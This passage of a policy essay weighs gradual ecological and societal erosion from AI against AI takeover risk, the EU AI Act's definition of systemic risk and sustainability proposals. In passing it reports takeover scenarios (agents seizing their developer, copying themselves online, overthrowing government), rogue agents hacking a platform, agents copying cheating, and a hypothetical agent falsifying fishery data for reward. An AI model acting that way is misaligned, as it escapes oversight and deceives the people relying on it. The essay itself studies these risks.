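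Resistance might fail, and Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people expecting superintelligence, which could happen before the technology exists. A slow decline might therefore provoke a sudden crisis before the decline is complete.

### How lost tolerance raises the danger

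A simple model shows how slow and sudden dangers combine. Suppose a society suffers one main shock a year, and the sizes of these shocks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that small shocks are common and large ones rare. The society collapses if a shock exceeds its tolerance, *T*. The chance of this in any one year is

$$P(\text{collapse}) = e^{-T}$$

| Tolerance | Chance of collapse in one year | Chance of collapse within 30 years |
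|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 43% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 78% |

Now suppose tolerance falls in equal steps, from 5 in the first year to 3 in the thirtieth. The first step raises the yearly chance of collapse from 0.67% to 0.72%, which nobody would notice, and no later step does visible harm either. The chance of a collapse at some point in the 30 years is about 48%, so the society is slightly more likely than not to survive. If it does, its leaders might conclude that the changes had been harmless, even though the yearly chance of collapse had risen more than sevenfold.

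They would have had few warnings. A society with a tolerance of 3 looks the same as one with a tolerance of 5 until a shock between those sizes hits, which happens about once in 23 years. At a tolerance of 3, the society could once have survived about 86% of the shocks that would now make it collapse, but people would probably still blame the shock.

Ecologists have reached a similar conclusion. In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) reviewed sudden changes in lakes, reefs, forests and other ecosystems. They found that many events can trigger a shift, but that a loss of resilience usually comes first. They therefore recommended that managers focus on maintaining resilience. Kasirzadeh draws on this research tradition for her account of thresholds.

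In the model, AI could also do the same damage by making shocks larger. The yearly chance of collapse is *e*<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>, where *T* is tolerance and *m* is the average shock size, so it depends only on the ratio between them. If the average shock grew by two thirds, perhaps because AI had made cyberattacks cheaper, the danger would be the same as if tolerance fell from 5 to 3. If both happened, the yearly chance of collapse would be about 17%.

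The numbers are invented, and a real society has many kinds of tolerance, some of which improve after a crisis. The result also depends on how rare large shocks are. If the chance of exceeding a given size were inversely proportional to the square of that size, the same loss of tolerance would multiply the yearly danger by 2.8 instead of 7.4. Tolerance matters least when the danger comes mainly from shocks that no society could survive.

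### The case for putting takeover first

A takeover by superintelligent AI could be a shock of that kind. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of this within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke at the same lectures, was also alarmed about how hard it is to make AI do what people intend.

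Christiano gave other estimates that month. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports one of them. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the chance that within a year AI would be powerful enough to overthrow the government at one in three. These estimates are compatible, since an AI that could seize power might not do so.

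These estimates are also judgments rather than measurements. Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at a US government institute, so his experience is unusually relevant, but Jedlička notes that leading researchers' outlooks range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic. Even a much lower estimate would still justify urgent work, because a successful takeover would probably leave no chance to correct the mistake.

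Adding a takeover to the model shows why timelines matter. The table gives the chance that a society suffers a takeover or a collapse while its tolerance declines as before. The middle column covers only the first three years of the decline.

| Action | Three years, with a 50% chance of takeover | Thirty years, with a 1% chance of takeover each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 62% |
| Halve the risk of takeover | 27% | 56% |
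| Stop the loss of tolerance | 51% | 40% |

If takeover is as likely and as near as Christiano fears, stopping three years of erosion achieves almost nothing. If the danger is small each year but lasts for decades, stopping the erosion helps far more than halving the risk of takeover. This comparison leaves out cost, and either task might be impossible.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different argument. This rough research note compares worlds in which AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The benefit of preventing a takeover equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future people would otherwise lose. The benefit of improving that future, for example by protecting public debate or preventing a coup, equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover,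 so a 50% chance halves the expected benefit.

Forethought concludes that work against takeover probably matters most if full automation is two to ten years away, and that work on improving the future matters most if it is more than ten years away. It also estimates that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, partly because extreme concentration of power would be less likely. Focusing on the earlier date therefore makes sense only for people who could reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more in that scenario. Forethought thinks this is plausible for researchers and officials who can start immediately, but less so for funders, who would struggle to spend large sums well so quickly.

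### Why erosion still matters

Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" disempowerment could happen within a few years, and is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. If the model society's tolerance eroded from 5 to 3 over five years, its chance of collapse in that time would be about 11%, compared with 3% if tolerance stayed at 5. After that, its chance of collapse would be 5% each year.

A takeover may also depend on weaknesses that already exist. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes a scenario from Christiano's interview in which AI agents gain control of the company that built them, copy themselves onto the internet, take over the infrastructure there and then overthrow the government. Christiano also warned that the leading companies' poor cybersecurity could let a rival country steal their models, which would make stopping harder even after people had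 recognized the danger. Better security, and essential services that can run without the internet, could slow a less capable AI or give people time to respond, though they might not defeat a superintelligence.

Political institutions matter for the same reason. According to Wells, Christiano hopes the risk will be lower because governments will slow AI development. They can do this only if officials understand the problem, trust the evidence and can enforce a decision. Suppose the chance of takeover is 50% without a slowdown and 20% with one. If growing distrust and confusion reduce the chance of a slowdown from 60% to 40%, the overall chance of takeover rises from 32% to 38%, even though they don't cause a takeover by themselves.

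This argument supports some kinds of resilience work much more than others. With three years left, a government could rehearse shutting down a dangerous system or require AI companies to improve their security, but it could do little to restore the variety of a region's crops or rebuild trust lost over decades. Christiano's estimates are therefore a good reason to prioritize takeover for now, especially for people with the skills to work on it. They are a weaker reason for an ecologist or a water engineer to change careers, since the estimates could be wrong and these specialists may have little to contribute to controlling superintelligence.

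### Existential, or merely serious?

A takeover would very likely be permanent, but nobody can measure its probability. Researchers have observed some kinds of erosion, such as the buildup of weed seeds in Arkansas, but have little evidence that the damage could become permanent worldwide.

The existential risk could be much lower than the model's 78% chance of collapse within 30 years, because most societies might rebuild. If one collapse in 100 were permanent, the existential risk would rise from about 0.2% to 0.8% as tolerance fell from 5 to 3. If half were permanent, it would rise from about 9% to 39%. The loss of tolerance multiplies the risk by the same factor in both cases, but only in the second would it be comparable to Christiano's estimates.

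*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to disempowerment. People could remain numerous and prosperous while losing any real say over the future, but the loss is permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. For example, a parliament might approve whatever laws an AI drafts. Its members' influence would be low but recoverable if they could dismiss the AI and learn to write laws again within a year. But voting to remove the AI might achieve nothing if nobody could run the courts or the tax system without it.

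Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment would go that far on its own. He thinks the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI, which pursues goals people did not intend, or leave power with a small group of people. He finds them much less worrying than an AI that deliberately seeks power. His view seems right if owners can still direct their AI systems and see the consequences. But competition could push people to hand control even to obedient systems, because a company whose directors check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide immediately.

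Differences between countries offer some protection, as response diversity does among fish or crops. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes the "global and permanent" loss that Kulveit describes less likely. If three regions each had an independent 30% chance of losing control permanently, the chance that all three would do so would be under 3%. If they used the same models and competed closely, that chance could approach 30%.

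Tracking both tolerance and recovery would give better evidence. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring and computer simulations but does not say how much accumulated harm would be too much. Simulations, like the tolerance example, show only what follows from their assumptions, so they cannot establish that a real society is growing weaker. Researchers could instead compare, over many years, how quickly hospitals, ports or power grids recover from outages of similar size, and whether recovery is slowest where organizations rely most on AI.

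*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that disempowerment could be gradual, and that commanders might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. It suggests long-running studies as one way to detect the change earlier. Counting how often officers accept an AI's advice would not be enough, because they should accept good advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly treats deference as disempowering only when it has effects such as distorting people's view of reality or leading them to judgments that are not truly their own. A military academy could run the same exercise every year and include some deliberately bad advice. If officers rejected less of the bad advice each year, they would be losing control, and if retraining no longer restored their judgment, the loss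 would begin to look permanent.

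## What these analyses add to other research on AI risk

AI safety researchers, ethicists and resilience researchers all worry about people who stop checking a machine. Any of them could have suggested, for example, that a military academy give its officers bad advice to see whether they still notice. They disagree about which harms matter most, how fast those harms will arrive and what would prevent them.

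### One app, four questions

Suppose every farm around a lake uses the same app to choose its fertilizer dose. Technical alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intended and stay under human control, would ask whether the app has learned to give good advice or only to get high ratings from farmers. A specialist in AI ethics, which covers fairness, privacy and other rights, would ask whether smallholders get worse advice than large farms. A resilience researcher would measure the phosphorus in the soil and sediment, and ask how many farms would make the same mistake at once.

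Someone compiling a taxonomy, or organized list, of AI risks would ask which large-scale harms the app might contribute to. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) selected 86 of 1,781 documents from academic databases and used them to identify 50 sources of risk and 13 categories of risk, including loss of control, warfare and environmental harm. They deliberately did not judge how plausible each risk was, so inclusion shows only that academics have written about it.

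| | Technical alignment | AI ethics | Risk taxonomies | Resilience analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Human control and perhaps survival | People's rights and fair treatment | Whole societies and economies | People and ecosystems as one system |
| What causes harm | Models with unintended aims | Biased data and careless or exploitative use | A long list, from biased data to arms races | Many systems that may each work as intended |
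| Over what time | Possibly suddenly, within years | Mostly now | Usually gradually | Years to centuries |
| Main evidence | Experiments on current models, and incidents | Audits and documented cases | Existing academic papers | Ecology, mathematical models and a few trials |
| Usual remedy | Better training, testing and monitoring | Audits, legal rights and human oversight | A basis for setting priorities | Diversity, spare capacity and slow-variable monitoring |

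The fields differ most in their evidence. Alignment researchers can run thousands of trials on current models, as Vaid did with agents that copied one another's cheating. They can also study real incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has cited one in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

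Research on AI ethics also has direct measurements. *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) cites an audit of Twitter, now X, which found that the ranking algorithm amplified posts hostile to opposing groups and that users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. The resilience analyses have no comparable large-scale evidence, and their best field evidence is still the small weed-sprayer trial in Arkansas.

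### Old ideas under new names

Computer scientists would recognize much of what resilience researchers describe. If a sprayer saves herbicide this year but leaves weed seeds for the next, alignment researchers would say it has a misspecified objective. Software that works on large irrigated farms but fails on small rain-fed ones is an example of distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the conditions where it is used.

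The taxonomy also includes many of the mechanisms that the Stockholm researchers describe. Among its 50 sources of risk are algorithmic monoculture, connected networks in which faults cascade, dependence on a few providers, operations too fast to correct and heavy reliance on AI in critical sectors. Another is the difficulty of noticing harm that builds up slowly, which resembles the "masking" phase of an Anthropocene trap. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks usually resemble climate change more than sudden events. This overlap between fields makes the mechanisms slightly more credible, although the papers may have drawn on the same earlier work.

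The treatment of ecosystems is a larger difference. Only one of the taxonomy's 50 sources, the energy that AI uses, directly concerns the environment, which otherwise mostly appears as something damaged by problems that begin elsewhere. Ecosystems can also take much longer to recover than software. A developer who finds a fault in the fertilizer app can restore last month's version in an hour, but the lake may stay murky for decades. This is probably the most useful warning that ecology offers software engineers, who rely heavily on being able to reverse updates.

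These analyses recommend monitoring slow variables even when current output looks healthy. The concept of response diversity also improves on the usual remedy for monoculture, because requiring farms to use several different models would not ensure that they react differently to a drought. Investors already follow the principle of diversifying responses, but AI researchers have seldom applied it to crops, fish or water supplies.

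Resilience researchers also point out that AI can cause harm while doing exactly what people ask. Pérez-Ortiz gives the example of self-driving cars. In the research she cites, automation reduced a vehicle's operating emissions by an average of 21%, but estimates of how much farther households would travel ranged from 2% to 47%. If this reduction applies to every mile, total operating emissions would fall by about 19% at the low end and rise by 16% at the high end. Alignment researchers would find no fault in such a car, since its passengers wanted to travel farther.

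### What the resilience analyses leave out

Resilience researchers say little about models that pursue aims of their own. Uuk and colleagues list deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share people's goals during development but behaves dangerously once people rely on it. This possibility undermines some remedies that ecologists recommend. For example, an AI agent that manages a fishery might alter survey data if its developers had rewarded it for healthy-looking stocks, so the survey would have to be beyond the agent's reach. Using a mixture of models would also protect the fishery less well if the models cooperated with one another.

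The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Most of the resilience analyses also describe how a harm could happen without estimating its probability, so a regulator cannot use them to rank it against other dangers. The taxonomy does not provide probabilities either. Alignment researchers do, as in Christiano's estimates of an AI takeover, but these are personal judgments.

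Tests on current systems would be easier to add. Researchers could have AI agents manage a simulated fishery where daily catches stay high while the stock shrinks, and record how many agents request an independent survey before raising the quota. They could then reward some of the agents for catches alone and see whether those agents request surveys less often. Such a test would cost far less than a field trial, although good behavior in a simulation would not guarantee good behavior in a real fishery.

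### What "systemic risk" means in European law

Ecologists look for systemic risk in the connections among farms, lakes and markets, whereas the AI Act ties it to the capabilities and reach of individual models. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' wide reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services that companies build on the models.

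artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* sets out how a model comes under these rules. It qualifies if technical tests reveal such capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training calculations.

Hacker and colleagues read "specific" to mean that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Models tend to invent fewer facts as they improve, and one test found rates of 40% for OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Invented facts may therefore fall outside the definition, even if millions of people believe them. Identical farming advice could also fall outside it if older chatbots gave equally uniform advice. But a lawyer might argue that such advice does count, because Kim and others found that more accurate models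 share more of their mistakes.

Environmental harm is a borderline case, because the definition does not mention the environment. Hacker and colleagues still think it qualifies, because the most advanced models use a disproportionate amount of electricity and water and climate change clearly affects the EU market. On that reading, the law would cover a large model's data center but probably miss a small model that led every farm around a lake to use too much fertilizer. Schön and colleagues count only the fertilizer harm as systemic.

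The Act is closer to the ecological meaning in some places. Uuk and colleagues quote a passage from its preamble about a single event setting off a chain reaction that affects an entire city. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to the environment, but it requires an incident or malfunction, so it would not cover harm from a fertilizer app that worked as intended for 20 years.

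Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may suit some of these risks better. It places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of how advanced their technology is. Hacker and colleagues argue that its broad wording can cover climate harm. The Act would also be a natural way to regulate recommender systems that amplify false claims about the climate.

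### What applies in late 2026

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

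Companies that sign and follow a code of practice from July 2025 are presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. The code lists four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions the environment among the wider risks to consider, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies and the AI Office will give the environment much attention.

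The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, whatever the size of the model. These rules are the closest to the concerns of resilience researchers, but they do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, high-risk uses include safety components of critical infrastructure, which might cover software that prevents a city's pumps from overloading. CADE's *EU begins enforcing AI Act transparency rules* says the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products.

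Hacker and colleagues want the EU to remove two conditions from its legal definition of systemic risk: the link to the most advanced models and the requirement of an effect on the EU market. Lawmakers could still limit the heaviest duties to large companies or powerful models, but they would say openly that the limit was there to keep the rules manageable. Removing the conditions would bring the legal meaning much closer to the ecological one, but it would require new legislation, whereas the Commission can adjust the computing threshold itself.

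### Four demands from the German assessment

Schön and colleagues propose four interventions. The table shows what each would involve and how feasible it seems.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | What regulators would need | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory assessment before release, large-scale use or major construction | Estimate direct and systemic harm and show that the benefits justify it | Standard methods and the power to refuse | Good for data centers, poor for models with unknown uses |
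| Independent checks instead of self-reporting | Give auditors access to data, models and environmental records | Trained auditors and common measures | Good for electricity and water, harder for indirect harm |
| A precautionary global framework | Keep AI's growth within planetary boundaries | An international agreement that divides the limits among countries | Poor for now |
| Democratic control of data, models and infrastructure | Share them and involve the people they affect | Public money and rules on access | Good for small specialized models, poor for the most powerful |

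The first proposal is hard to apply to general-purpose models because their developers cannot foresee every use. OpenAI could measure the electricity used to train a model, but it could not predict how the model would affect a lake in Wisconsin. The company that sells the fertilizer app could make at least a rough prediction, so the duty to assess ecological harm makes more sense for companies that sell AI for a particular use.

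People with very different concerns support independent checks on AI companies. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from several AI safety groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. The groups ask the EU to verify what AI companies say about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations. An auditor with access to a company's computing records could check its electricity use on the same visit.

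Researchers in these fields may disagree about the fourth proposal. Open models would help poorer countries adapt AI to local crops, but a developer who publishes a model cannot later withdraw it from someone who wants to use it to attack a power grid. A sensible compromise would be to share crop models and weather data freely while restricting the few models that could do exceptional damage.

### The Earth alignment principle

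Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, borrow the language of alignment research. They want governments, companies and investors to align the development and use of AI with "planetary stability and stewardship for the benefit of humankind". They describe a range from strong misalignment to strong alignment, and set three criteria for strong alignment. First, AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. Second, people everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, without a concentration of power. Third, AI should support social cohesion, trust and reliable information.

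The paper presents the principle as more demanding than a rule to do no harm, because it calls for AI to contribute actively to sustainability. But the first criterion includes the words "or at least", so almost any product that does not make things worse would meet it.

Developers would have to include the principle in their risk assessments and reconsider business models, such as advertising, that profit from higher consumption. Governments would require environmental reporting that also covers misinformation and other social effects. They would consider labeling an AI system "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" if it could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system.

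The labels would be hard to apply in Europe, where the Act defines high-risk uses by their danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. They would also miss harm that builds up from many small causes. If 1,000 farming products each raised the phosphorus flowing into a country's lakes by 0.02%, the total increase would be 20%, but no single product would threaten the Earth system. A limit on the phosphorus entering each lake would address the problem whatever software the farmers used, and environmental agencies already know how to set such limits.

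Falk and Gaffney (2026) make the principle more specific in a later position paper, *What an Earth Aligned Economy Now Requires from AI Hyperscalers*, addressed to the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They ask these companies to match new electricity demand with additional clean power in the same region, ideally hour by hour. They also ask the companies to publish their energy, water and emissions figures, and to prioritize uses of AI that could cut emissions by billions of tons.

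The first two demands are measurable and increasingly urgent. According to the International Energy Agency, data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and consumption by AI-focused data centers grew by around 50% in 2025. The third demand is much harder to check. Falk and Gaffney cite one estimate that AI could prevent about 1.4 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year by 2035 and another of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons of greenhouse gases. They warn that no company can claim a share of these savings. They also want the benefits to outweigh the emissions that AI enables elsewhere, such as in oil drilling, but accept that nobody can simply subtract one from the other.

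### Planet-centered AI

Pérez-Ortiz would require more of the people who build models. She distinguishes tame problems, which have a clear goal and a measurable result, from wicked ones, in which people disagree about the goal and any intervention changes the system. Turning the turbines of a wind farm to produce the most power is fairly tame, and ordinary methods are good enough. Using AI to protect wildlife is wicked, because monitoring can change how people use the land and threaten their privacy. The requirements become stricter as a problem becomes more wicked, so that not every small project needs a planet-wide assessment.

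For a wicked problem, developers would first map the system and explain how the model's output is supposed to improve it. They would then test the model under conditions unlike those in its training data, look for rebound effects and shared failures, and compare the model with simple rules and with using no AI. After release, regulators would require independent monitoring of people and ecosystems as well as the model, with agreed warning signs that would trigger changes to the model or its withdrawal.

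Some of this is easy to adopt. The Arkansas trial compared the precision sprayer with ordinary blanket spraying. If the farm had agreed to raise the sprayer's sensitivity whenever the weed count doubled, it would have raised it in the second year, when the count had more than tripled. Mapping a whole social-ecological system is much harder, and two competent teams could draw its boundaries in different places. Pérez-Ortiz accepts that evaluation is still an open problem and that the research could take decades.

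Her proposed test of the approach also needs a comparison group of places that use no AI. To check her claim that narrowly optimized AI tends to worsen instability, she suggests comparing such systems with planet-centered ones. If the planet-centered systems did better, that would support her method, but the narrowly optimized ones might still be better than no AI.

### How much the fields use one another's work

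The sustainability researchers cite some of the work on AI safety. Gaffney and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on AI risk by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. Schön and colleagues cite the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues and the 2021 paper by Galaz and colleagues. Pérez-Ortiz cites Galaz, Schön and the study of Anthropocene traps in a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, so ideas from sustainability research have begun to reach people who build AI.

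Some researchers also work across the fields. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguished sudden catastrophe from accumulative risk, co-wrote both the taxonomy and the critique of the EU's definition. The Earth alignment paper came out of a workshop organized by the US National Academy of Sciences, Nobel Prize Outreach and Microsoft. Its authors include Galaz, the AI ethics researcher Virginia Dignum and Amy Luers of Microsoft.

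The exchange looks uneven, however. The taxonomy's main text does not discuss the Stockholm research, although it covers several of the same mechanisms. Most of these links are citations, reviews or statements of principle. An experiment that ecologists and alignment researchers design together, such as the simulated fishery, would better show whether they can learn anything from each other.

### Does the ecological view distract from urgent dangers?

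An AI safety researcher could reasonably object that regulators do not have time to work on fertilizer. The open letter to EU leaders uses "systemic risk" to describe models that can carry out dangerous cyberattacks and AI systems that have attacked European computers after escaping control. If Christiano's estimates of the probability of an AI takeover are even roughly right, officials who can reduce that danger should not spend the next year working on phosphorus.

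This objection is strong for the AI Office, which has to divide its attention among many duties. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension over whether the code of practice should focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to risks that already affect people, such as discrimination. Adding every indirect environmental effect to these risks could slow work on dangerous models without helping ecosystems much.

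The objection is much weaker outside that office. Agriculture ministries, fisheries agencies and water regulators can set limits on pollution, require backup pumps and pay for independent surveys without taking anyone away from work on dangerous models or waiting for a new definition of systemic risk.

Pérez-Ortiz responds to the related objection that a planetary view is unnecessary because safety research already deals with long-term catastrophe. She replies that safety research is about whether AI systems behave as people intend, while she examines what happens when millions of people act on those intentions. The example of self-driving cars supports her argument, since better control of the cars would not reduce the extra travel.

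For now, it is probably best to keep the AI Office focused on the most dangerous models and leave most ecological harm to the agencies that already regulate it. Those agencies can count fish or measure phosphorus, but they would need AI companies to tell them how many farms, boats or water companies rely on the same model, which they cannot easily find out themselves. Companies could report this with little effort, and requiring them to do so would show where a single fault could do the most damage.
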